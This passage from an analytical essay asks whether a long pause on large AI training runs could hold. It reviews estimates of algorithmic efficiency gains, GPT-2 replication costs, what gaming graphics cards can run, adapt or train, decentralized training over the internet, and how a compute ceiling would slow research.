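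As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the training compute, and scored higher. A tenfold reduction in that time corresponds to about 40× a year. But the newer model writes much longer answers, so it costs more to run despite being smaller, which offsets some of the savings from training.

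The alternative is to fit a statistical model, an equation that relates capability to compute and time across many AI systems. The most quoted estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that they studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is 2.7× a year, usually rounded to 3×. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a range of roughly 2× to 6× a year, which matches that interval. A later recalculation with updated data, listed in Epoch AI's review, gives a wider range of 1.5× to 64×.

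Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a newer approach. They first placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same tests. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k × log F + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k they compared models of different sizes from the same family, whose makers had used much the same methods. With k fixed, the capability of every other model reveals its b. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the old capability with a log F that is smaller by Δb/k. The main result was 6× a year, with values from 2× to 50× depending on the family. The weak point is k, because a small error in it changes the answer a great deal, and as Scher points out,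 the main analysis took it from only 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures capability by the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. It calculates how much compute growth would explain the whole improvement, subtracts the actual growth, and attributes the rest to better methods. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given capability falls 3.5× a year, with an interval from about 2× to 37×. The estimate of how much extra compute helps is again based on just two model families.

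Epoch AI's review of these studies puts the rate at about 10× a year for all training, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 50×, and describes this as a guess that might change from one day to the next.

The last column of the table shows how long the price of a fixed capability would take to fall by a factor of G = 1,000 under each estimate. This time is ln G / ln(a × h), with h = 1.4.

| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall in compute | Interval | Years until cost falls 1,000-fold |
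|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model, pre-training only | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 4.8 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Statistical model | 3.5× | 2× to 37× | 4.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical model | 6× | 2× to 50× | 3.2 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement from all studies | 10× | 2× to 50× | 2.6 |
| Scher, median | Cheapest model at each level | 16× | none given | 2.2 |
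| Scher, overall view | Judgement | 20× | 2× to 200× | 2.1 |
| Scher, weighted mean | Cheapest model at each level | 60× | none given | 1.6 |

The yearly rates differ by a factor of twenty, but the waiting times differ only by a factor of three, because waiting time depends on the logarithm of the rate. Even at 2× a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, a thousandfold fall would take about ten years. For a pause of several decades, whether the true rate is 10× or 60× therefore matters far less than whether any such rate would continue for that long.

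### Why the estimates differ

Few models have both a reliable compute estimate and a comparable test score, so one unusual model can determine the estimated trend. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in Scher's data to reach a score of 45, and it used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with much less. A week of research can't explain that difference, yet the trend line for this score shows the compute needed falling by a factor of 30,000 a year. Removing Grok 3 still leaves a rate in the thousands. Excluding this score level entirely, while keeping Scher's other weights, cuts the weighted mean from 57× to about 25×. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI's review, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute, which would imply a 5^12-fold improvement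 a year, or about 244 million times.

A commenter on Scher's post argued that the whole result depended on Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1, because their makers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted mean fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The commenter withdrew the claim, but still preferred the median and thought that a method whose estimates vary so widely is unreliable. Both then forecast the least compute a model with a score of 65 would need by 29 September 2026, starting from 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP a year earlier. Scher's forecast implied a fall of 20× and the commenter's a fall of about 13×, so they disagreed much less about the future than about the method. The deadline has passed, but a fair check would need the 2025 version of the index, because Scher expected the index's mix of benchmarks to change.

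Laboratories also differ greatly in skill. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among smaller models, some developers used compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others. Even within one company, after allowing for release dates, models near the top of the range were about 40 times more efficient than those near the bottom. If a wasteful laboratory reaches a score first and an efficient one reaches it later, the tracking method counts the difference as progress over time. Mertens and colleagues attribute a 7.5× efficiency gain between early 2023 and late 2024, or only about 3× a year, to methods the whole field shares.

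Statistical models have a similar problem because they usually assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. If the laboratories with the best methods also have the most compute, the model attributes some of the gains from those methods to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. It overestimates progress if the best methods belong to laboratories with small budgets. The economist Parker Whitfill raised this objection, and Epoch AI's reviewer, who had made the assumption in an earlier paper, conceded that true progress might be as much as nine times slower than that paper estimated.

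The studies also count different things. The 3× estimate leaves out post-training, the later phase in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason at length before it answers. Scher's test scores include the benefits of post-training, but his compute figures mostly leave out the compute it used. He thinks this was less than a tenth of the total for nearly all the models he used. Companies publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to measure the trend properly.

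Benchmarks make progress look faster than it is. Developers tune newer models to do well on popular tests, and some test questions leak into the training data, so a small recent model may match an old large one's scores and still be less useful. Scher's index also favours recent models because it includes tasks, such as operating software tools, that hardly anyone trained models for in 2023.

The price of using models provides a partial check. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by 5× to 10× a year. It attributes about 3× to better algorithms, after comparing only openly available models to remove the effect of competition and adjusting for the fall in hardware prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with Ho's result and a guess of 4× by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The three figures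 are close, but they confirm one another less than they seem to, because the first concerns the price of running models, Ho's concerns the compute needed to pre-train them, and Amodei's is only an impression.

Very high rates are also hard to believe over long periods. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart, and at 10× a year, methods would have become about a million times more efficient in that time. Epoch AI's reviewer found this surprising because the two designs are not very different. Better data probably explains much of the gain, and some improvements save more compute in larger training runs. For recent years, 3× looks too low because it leaves out post-training, and 60× depends too much on a few unusual models. A rate near 10× is a reasonable guess for 2023 to 2025, but not a sound basis for projecting decades ahead.

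### What it costs to match GPT-2

The case of GPT-2 avoids most of these difficulties, because the target has stayed the same for seven years and people have repeatedly paid to reach it. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, which comes to about $43,000 at the rental price of the time, $8 an hour for each chip. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, trained a model that did slightly better on the same set of 22 tests. Willison (2026) quotes his account of the run, which took 3.04 hours on eight H100s and cost about $73. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or roughly 2.5× a year.

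The record has fallen several times since. Karpathy's project, *nanochat*, lists a run of 2.02 hours on 4 March 2026, for about $48. The largest saving in that series, from 2.76 hours to 2.02, came from switching to different training texts. On 9 March the time fell to 1.80 hours. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, an AI system working without human help found all the improvements in that run by experimenting on a smaller model. At the same rental price the run costs about $43, a thousandth of the 2019 cost. The software company Apidog lists a later run of 1.65 hours, which would cost about $40.

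So a thousandfold fall in cost took about seven years here, longer than any of the headline estimates in the table predict. The $43 also covers only the final run, not the experiments people ran to learn how to do it so cheaply.

Part of the 2.5× comes from cheaper hardware. The number of operations required for GPT-2 training has fallen by only 1.6× to 1.7× a year since 2019, according to two analyses cited by METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Cheaper hardware and better use of it would then account for the remaining factor of about 1.5, which is close to the long-run rate for hardware.

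METR studied a related contest, in which programmers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard on eight H100s as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026 they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31, or more than 6× a year. But the early entrants mostly applied techniques that other researchers had already published. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to imported ideas, 3 to adapted ones, and 1.6 to ideas the contestants invented. A short series that starts from a program well behind the state of the art will show rapid progress however fast the field as a whole is advancing.

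GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards, and METR warns that results at this size may not hold for the largest models. If the most important improvements help large models more, the GPT-2 series understates progress for the systems a pause would target.

### Catching up and advancing

Nearly all these figures describe what Scher calls *catch-up*, which is how long it takes after someone reaches a capability for others to reach it with less compute. Progress at the frontier is instead how much newer methods improve the best models anyone can build. It is harder to measure because it requires knowing how well a very large model would have performed if trained with older methods.

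Catching up is easier because a developer who knows that something is possible can aim straight for it, and the methods often leak or appear in print. The developer can also learn from the leading model through *distillation*, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the performance of Google's language model BERT and took about 3 per cent of the compute used to train the original. But that 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train BERT, which had to exist before DistilBERT could imitate it. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability but does not by itself produce a greater one.

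Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of frontier models to the amount of compute, which grew about 5,000-fold over the period they studied. Better methods mattered much more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute used to train the smallest model that reached a modest score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold, from about 10^23 FLOP to 2.5 × 10^21, which is roughly what the gaming computer in the earlier example could perform in a year. With small developers included, the fall was nearly 8,000-fold.

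For a pause, it therefore matters whether anyone has already built the dangerous system. If a company trained one before the pause began, others know that it can be done and may have a model to copy, so the catch-up rates are the relevant ones. If the pause began before anyone had trained one, nobody knows how much compute the first would take, and there is no model to distil. People working in secret on small computers would then have to surpass everything the largest data centres had produced, and none of these estimates measures how quickly they could do that.

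## What can be run and trained on a personal computer

The owner of a good gaming computer can run an AI model someone else has trained, adapt that model to a new purpose, or train a model from scratch. Alexander's remark about laptops is about training from scratch, which takes far more compute than the other two.

Nvidia's RTX 5090, the top gaming graphics card of 2025, has a top speed of about 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s. A program that reaches 40 per cent of that speed sustains 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Running a model with 32 billion parameters, or weights, takes about two operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of a word) that it writes. Training it takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, because the program also has to work backwards through the model to correct the weights.

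| Task | Operations (FLOP) | Time on one card |
|---|---|---|
| Run: write an answer of 10,000 tokens | 6 × 10^14 | 8 seconds |
| Adapt: train further on 100 million tokens | 2 × 10^19 | 3 days |
| Train from nothing on 1 trillion tokens | 2 × 10^23 | 76 years |

These times cover only the arithmetic. Running the model is slower in practice, because the card spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. Training needs far more memory than running, so adapting a model of this size on one card requires methods that change only a small part of the model.

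### Running a finished model

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the models that fit on one gaming card trail the best models anywhere by 6 to 12 months. The card's memory limits how large a model it can run. After compression, each parameter takes about 0.54 bytes, so a 40-billion-parameter model needs about 20 gibibytes. The text being processed and the supporting software need nearly 9 more. This fits on an RTX 5090, which has just under 30 gibibytes and cost under $2,500 at the time.

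The lag depended on the test. It was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning, and 6.3 months on an index that combines several benchmarks. On LM Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, it was 12.4 months. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74 per cent in July 2025, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 per cent in December 2024.

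Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks. The memory limit of 40 billion parameters is also too high for some models that reason at length. It assumes 8,000 tokens of text, but some reasoning models average 20,000, which by the same arithmetic would lower the limit to about 25 billion.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research through October 2026, includes no newer measurement for gaming cards. Its later comparisons cover all sizes of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. In October, it put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. Many of these models are much too big for a home computer. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3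 has 235 billion parameters and would fill about 127 gigabytes even when compressed, four times the memory of an RTX 5090. The lag for a gaming card is therefore probably longer than four months, and the 2025 range is still the best estimate.

This finding shows where people can run a finished model. It doesn't support the laptop argument, because companies trained these models in data centres, often with the help of larger models. A ceiling on training could slow the development of better small models if governments set it low enough to cover them. It would not affect models people have already downloaded, which work without an internet connection.

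A gaming card also can't run thousands of copies of this year's best model at once, as a large company's computers can, although it can soon produce answers as good as last year's. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of reaching a given score fell fastest for the highest scores, by a factor of 31 a year in the top band of GPQA-Diamond results and only 1.7 in the lowest. But the total cost of testing new models stayed level or rose, because the newer models were bigger and reasoned for longer.

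### Adapting a released model

Adapting a model means continuing its training on new material, usually with a small fraction of the original compute. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that they trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, then taught it to follow instructions with another 14.8 billion, a little over 1 per cent as many.

Released weights therefore let a small group benefit from someone else's large training run. According to Epoch AI's data, the Chinese company Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, whose weights it published in January 2026. The gaming card above would need 2,300 years to perform that many operations. Anyone who downloads the weights can skip that computation, although a model of that size needs better hardware than one gaming card.

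Small companies already improve models released by larger ones. According to *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, Nous Research built Hermes 4.3 on ByteDance's base model Seed-OSS-36B and did all the further training on machines in data centres that communicated over the open internet. Compressed versions of Hermes 4.3 fit on ordinary graphics cards. Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines to improve Alibaba's QwQ-32B by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from automatic scores. Most of the machines only had to run the model and send back its attempts, so slow connections mattered less than in ordinary training.

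Adapting an existing model can make it much more capable. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on the outputs of its own, much larger R1. In Epoch AI's data, that version scored 62 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 47 per cent for Alibaba's own instruction-following version. This technique, called distillation, would become less productive if a pause kept stronger models from appearing. Reinforcement learning, however, needs only problems whose answers a program can check, not a stronger model to imitate.

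A limit on training compute can't undo any of this, because it applies only to future runs. Governments could order websites to remove the weights, but they couldn't erase private copies. They could also make adapting a large model illegal by counting the original run towards the compute of every adapted version, but inspectors would still have to find jobs that may need only a few machines for a few days. A pause can stop further releases, but the models already published would remain available, and some have dangerous abilities. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

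### How long until one card can train a large model

In a year the gaming card supplies

2 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 s ≈ 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

This is about 400 times too little for a run of 10^24 FLOP, which is about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for V3.2, an open-weight model released in December 2025. It is about 400,000 times too little for a run of 10^27 FLOP, which is twice Epoch AI's rough estimate for xAI's Grok 4. The table applies the earlier formula, ln G / ln g, where G is the gap and g is the combined yearly gain from better methods and chips.

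| Combined gain per year | Example of how it could arise | Years to match a 10^24 run | Years to match a 10^27 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | methods and chips each improve 1.4× | 8.6 | 18.6 |
| 2.5× | the fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 | 6.5 | 14.1 |
| 4× | methods improve 3×, chips about 1.4× | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| 13× | methods improve 10×, chips 1.3× | 2.3 | 5.0 |

Counting from the end of 2026, one card could match today's 10^24 FLOP training runs between 2029 and 2035, and today's 10^27 FLOP runs between about 2032 and 2045. The run itself would take another year. These dates assume that the trend continues unchanged, which a pause might prevent.

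The yearly gain affects the dates much more than the details of the computer do. Someone who used four cards instead of one and ran them for two years instead of one would have eight times the compute. That would bring the date forward by three years if the yearly gain is 2×, and by a year and a half if it is 4×. If the card were twice as fast as assumed, the dates would move by a year at most.

Memory is a more serious omission. The calculation counts only the operations a card can perform, but during training the computer also has to hold the model in memory, along with the corrections to its weights and the optimizer's running records. Future methods would have to make models smaller as well as reduce the computation needed to train them, or home computers would need far more memory. The dates in the table are therefore more likely to be too early than too late for a single card.

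These estimates also refer to capabilities that today's developers can reach with 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP. If a dangerous system would take 10^30 FLOP with today's methods, the gap grows by another factor of 1,000, which adds ten years at 2× a year, five at 4×, and less than three at 13×. At the two highest rates, even this larger gap would close within the several decades that Bensinger wanted a pause to last.

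### The argument from the brain

Extrapolation can't show that training will keep getting cheaper until it fits on a home computer, because there might be a minimum amount of compute below which no method works. Matthew Barnett used the human brain to argue that any such minimum is low. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he took Carlsmith's median estimate of how much computation the brain performs, about 10^15 FLOP/s. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so a person's brain has by the age of thirty performed roughly

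10^15 × 9.5 × 10^8 ≈ 10^24 FLOP.

Barnett argued that if a brain can learn everything a capable adult knows with this much computation, an artificial system should eventually be able to do the same. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly twenty times as much.

The brain also uses very little power. Barnett put it at 12 watts, although the usual textbook figure is closer to 20. An H100's top speed equals Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, but the 20,000-chip cluster described earlier would draw about 1,250 watts per H100. By this crude comparison, the brain is 60 to 100 times more efficient. Barnett concluded that a trained system as capable as a person might eventually run on a consumer device. He added that the brain needn't be the limit, since it did not evolve to be as cheap as possible to produce in an industrial economy.

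One objection is that hundreds of millions of years of evolution have already shaped a newborn's brain, so thirty years of life may be more like adapting a trained model than training one from scratch. The 10^24 figure would then leave out the part of training that took the most computation.

Barnett replied in the comments on his essay that the human genome is too small for parents to pass on anything like a trained network. Its roughly three billion letters would fit in less than a gigabyte, while the weights of even a modest language model fill many gigabytes. Only part of the genome seems to carry information about the brain, and a much smaller part differs between humans and chimpanzees.

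This reply answers only half of the objection. The genome can't store much learned knowledge, but it can store a good design for a learning system, and a short design may take a very long search to find. The brain's design evolved through trial and error across an enormous number of animals. Researchers may need many expensive experiments to find methods as efficient as the brain's, and they can't infer how many from the size of the genome. But once they found those methods, anyone who knew them could train a system without repeating the search. The objection is therefore a better reason to expect a long delay than a permanent barrier.

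Another commenter complained that Barnett assumed training algorithms as good as human learning. Barnett replied that he had only said this would *eventually* be possible, provided that algorithms kept improving during the pause. That makes his claim more plausible but less useful for predicting when it would happen. If researchers found methods that need only 10^24 FLOP and then found nothing better, the gaming card would still be 400 times too slow, and chips that improve 1.4× a year would take about 18 years to close the gap. Carlsmith's estimate is also very uncertain. If the brain's true figure were a hundred times higher, chips alone would need nearly 14 more years.

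### Pooling many machines

People who want to train a forbidden model can combine many computers instead of waiting for one that is powerful enough. The main obstacle is the speed of their internet connections, because in ordinary training the machines exchange their corrections to the weights after every step. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second would need about eight days for one exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Training would require around 235,000 exchanges, which would take some 5,000 years.

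Developers have found ways to reduce the traffic between machines that train a model together. With a method called DiLoCo, each machine trains alone for as many as 500 steps before sharing its results, which cuts the traffic 500-fold and lowers quality only slightly. Developers can also compress the data the machines send. Pluralis Research, which develops training over the internet, splits the model so that each machine holds only a few layers and passes compressed results to the next. Graphics cards with little memory can then help train a model too large for any one of them to hold.

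The table compares four such runs. Where developers did not report total compute, the figure is six operations per parameter per token. The last column shows how long the single gaming card would take to do each run's computation.

| Run | Machines | Compute (FLOP) | Years on one card |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10^22 | 24 |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | about 20 groups, each with eight Nvidia B200s | 4.8 × 10^23 | 190 |
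| Pluralis-8B, May to June 2026 | mostly consumer cards, about 60 outside contributors at a time | 3.1 × 10^22 | 12 |
| Pluralis-13B, September 2026 | a mixture of home and rented machines | 5 × 10^21 | 2 |

Covenant-72B used the most compute, but hardly any of it can have come from home computers. Each participant needed at least eight B200s, which are data-centre chips, and Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports that there were about twenty participants. *Orion-100B*, an announcement from the rival developer Macrocosmos, puts the cost at about $50 an hour for each participant and says that "almost no one can join". Macrocosmos' own model is larger, at 100 billion parameters. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls it the largest run of its kind, which is true of model size but not of compute. The run used 48 older data-centre chips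 in five American data centres.

Pluralis-8B is better evidence about consumer hardware. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026) reports that 330 outside machines took part over 40 days. Of these, 55 per cent had gaming cards (the RTX 4090 and 5090), and the rest had professional or data-centre cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet the run kept a steady pace and reached 63 per cent of the efficiency of an ordinary H100 cluster. An earlier Pluralis run trained a slightly smaller model on more than 1,700 consumer-grade cards. The company describes Pluralis-13B as a test of its upgraded system, which explains the small total.

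Still, the typical contributor to Pluralis-8B was probably not using a home computer. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a download speed of 703 megabits a second, which suggests rented servers with gaming graphics cards. Pluralis also supplied 44 machines, including all those that ran the first and last parts of the model. Requests to join came from only 612 different internet addresses.

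Even so, pooling gaming cards could make enforcement hard before training fits on a single personal computer. If they ran as efficiently as an ordinary cluster, 400 cards could perform 10^24 FLOP in a year. At 63 per cent of that efficiency, the level Avraham and colleagues measured, it would take about 630 cards, far fewer than the 1,700 in the earlier Pluralis run. A determined group could therefore probably match a 10^24 FLOP run now.

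A run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 630,000 cards running for a year, and probably many more, because DiLoCo loses efficiency as the number of machines grows. Going from one machine to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 machines would need six times as many operations as a data centre for the same result. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, which simulates proteins for medical research, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that speed, it would perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days, about as much as GPT-4's training took.

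Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20× a year since 2020, while frontier training had recently grown 5× a year. In December 2025 the largest internet runs were still a thousand times smaller than the biggest runs in data centres. If both trends held, the gap would close in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI thought it unlikely that such projects would gather enough machines this decade. The runs of 2026 support that doubt, since Covenant-72B's total training compute falls within the range of 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP that Epoch AI gave for the largest earlier runs, with no sign of another twentyfold rise.

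According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a community that trains over the internet may have no central point of control. Today's projects are easier to find and stop. Pluralis shows its runs on a public dashboard, and it operates a single server that controls which machines may join and can cut them off by refusing to renew their credentials. A government that wanted to stop Pluralis-8B could have started with the company. A secret group could run a similar server, but it could not openly ask strangers to contribute machines, so it would have to own or rent most of them.

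## Whether training would keep getting cheaper during a pause

Estimates of when a gaming card might match today's large training runs are based on methods and chips continuing to improve at their recent pace. Methods and chips improved that quickly while companies were making their largest runs several times bigger every year. A pause would end that growth, and governments might also restrict research or chip development.

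### Where the 22,000-fold gain came from

Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which inventions were responsible.

They began with ablation experiments, which replace one component of a model with an older version and measure how much more compute the model then needs to perform as well. They used a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and varied five parts of it, including how it records word order and the rule that adjusts its weights during training. Most of the newer versions cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together with the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, the design it replaced, they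 cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

Gundlach and colleagues then included published estimates for three improvements they had not tested: activating only part of the model for each word (2×), better training text (3×) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6×). This brought the total to about 76×, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

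They suspected that some inventions are *scale-dependent improvements*, whose advantage grows with the amount of compute used. To test this, they trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters. For both designs, the error L approached its minimum as a power of compute:

L − L_min = A × C^(−α),

where α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. If an LSTM needs compute C_L to match a transformer trained with C, then

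C_L / C ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39.

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9× at a lenient error target and 29× at a stricter one. A modern transformer and one without the main refinements since 2017 had almost the same α, so those refinements help about equally at every size.

The other scale-dependent improvement was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended that developers spend most additional compute on larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that model size and the amount of training text should grow together. Following the 2020 rule wastes more compute as training runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from a formula and don't know how many developers followed either rule.

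These results give a total gain of 3,360× when extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. The transformer accounts for 352×, the new allocation rule for 3.7×, and everything else for about 2.6×. The first two, which depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of the gain when measured in logarithms, the usual way to divide up a product. A factor of 6.5 between the 3,360× total and the original 22,000× remains unexplained.

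The largest experimental models took roughly 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure extrapolates the curves about 100,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues tested the effect of making the gap between the two exponents 25 per cent larger or smaller. With the curves held fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. With the coefficients held fixed instead, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The two scale-dependent changes still supplied most of the gain. Epoch AI, reviewing an earlier version, pointed out that the pattern might change at larger scales. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but the 88 per cent figure depends on curves that nobody has tested at the 2023 scale.

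### What a ceiling would slow without any ban on research

If this account is right, much of what researchers measured as algorithmic progress came from using one invention in ever larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large transformers that activate only part of the model for each word. Their efficiency appears to rise 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so that comparison shows no progress. A ceiling on training would end this kind of growth immediately.

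This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the laptop argument concerns the compute needed for a fixed, dangerous capability. A new scale-dependent method would save the most compute on exactly the large runs that would be banned during a pause. Suppose someone found a successor that improved on the transformer just as the transformer improved on the LSTM. The fitted curves imply that a run that now takes 10^27 FLOP would then take about 10^23, which fifty gaming cards could perform in a year. The curves are even less reliable at that scale, but a single discovery could still make up for many years of slow progress.

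It is uncertain whether anyone could make such a discovery without large computers. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a University of Chicago study of this question. The researchers reviewed the history of several model families and classed each advance as compute-independent if it also helps small models, or compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm until a lot of compute is available. They tested some of the advances on a reduced version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, where three compute-independent advances together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. The researchers put the transformer's gain at 10× to 50× at large scale, and Josephson guesses that compute-dependent advances account for about 99 per cent of the total gain. He concludes that restrictions on hardware would slow the discovery of the most valuable methods, though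 smaller improvements would continue.

The evidence for the part about discovery is thin. Nearly all the compute-dependent advances the team found were the transformer and its derivatives. One of their main examples, multi-query attention, reduces the memory a model needs but does not reduce the compute needed for training. The transformer itself did not require a huge computer. In 2017, Google researchers trained the larger of their first two versions in three and a half days on one machine with eight chips.

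Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few projects can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100 GPUs. Both may be right. If so, the effect of a pause depends on whether researchers can still use clusters of that size.

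Even then, researchers couldn't test their methods at large scale. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale. Under a ceiling, people could keep publishing promising methods without knowing which would work in a forbidden run. Someone secretly training a dangerous system would have to risk using methods that might fail at that scale.

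### How much slower progress might become

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* expresses the dependence on experiments as an equation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here A is the efficiency of training methods and E is the compute used for experiments. The parameter β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. A grows exponentially as long as E does. The paper uses this model to estimate the effect of the slower growth in compute that OpenAI projected for after about 2028. It estimates that AI systems that succeed at month-long software tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

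A pause that held E constant would have a larger effect. Solving the equation for that case gives

A(t) = A(0) × (1 + βgt)^(1/β),

where g is the growth rate of A when the pause begins. Methods keep improving, but ever more slowly. Suppose that they were improving 3× a year, so that g is ln 3, or about 1.1, and that β is 1. They would become 12 times more efficient in the first ten years of the pause and 34 times in thirty. At the old rate, ten years would have brought a factor of 59,000.

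The table applies this to the gaming card, which is about 400,000 times too slow to complete a 10^27 FLOP run in a year. The β values are illustrative, not measured.

| Methods during the pause | Years to close the gap if chips improve 1.4× a year | Years if chips stop improving |
|---|---|---|
| Keep improving 3× a year | 9 | 12 |
| Slow down, β = 0.3 | 19 | about 140 |
| Slow down, β = 1 | 28 | never, in practice |
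| Stop improving | 38 | never |

Slower research alone would delay the laptop problem by ten or twenty years. Even if methods stopped improving entirely, continued improvement in chips would bring it about within four decades. For a pause to last a century, progress in both methods and chips would have to slow drastically.

The assumption that E stays constant could be wrong in either direction. A company barred from training a larger model can give the idle chips to its researchers. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* predicts something similar if the American senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to halt data centre construction were adopted. Companies would invest in better research on the machines they have, so a one-year freeze might delay frontier AI by only months. A long and credible pause might have the opposite effect. Investors would have less reason to fund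 research whose results nobody is allowed to use, and chipmakers would lose their most lucrative customers, which would slow hardware progress as well.

### Better data and copied models

A pause would do much less to slow progress that comes from better data. Epoch AI suspects that data account for most of the recent gains. Developers used to train models on raw web pages, but they now use heavily filtered text and material written by other models for particular skills. They also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, a training-data supplier, reportedly had revenue of more than $1 billion. In the year before the review, models improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explain more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

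Gundlach and colleagues found that better data could have contributed less in the period up to 2023. In a large comparison they cite, most of the older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, although the creators of the newest claimed a factor of 10. We can learn little from that comparison about the synthetic text and practice problems that companies have used since. Better data may therefore have mattered little up to 2023 but a great deal afterwards.

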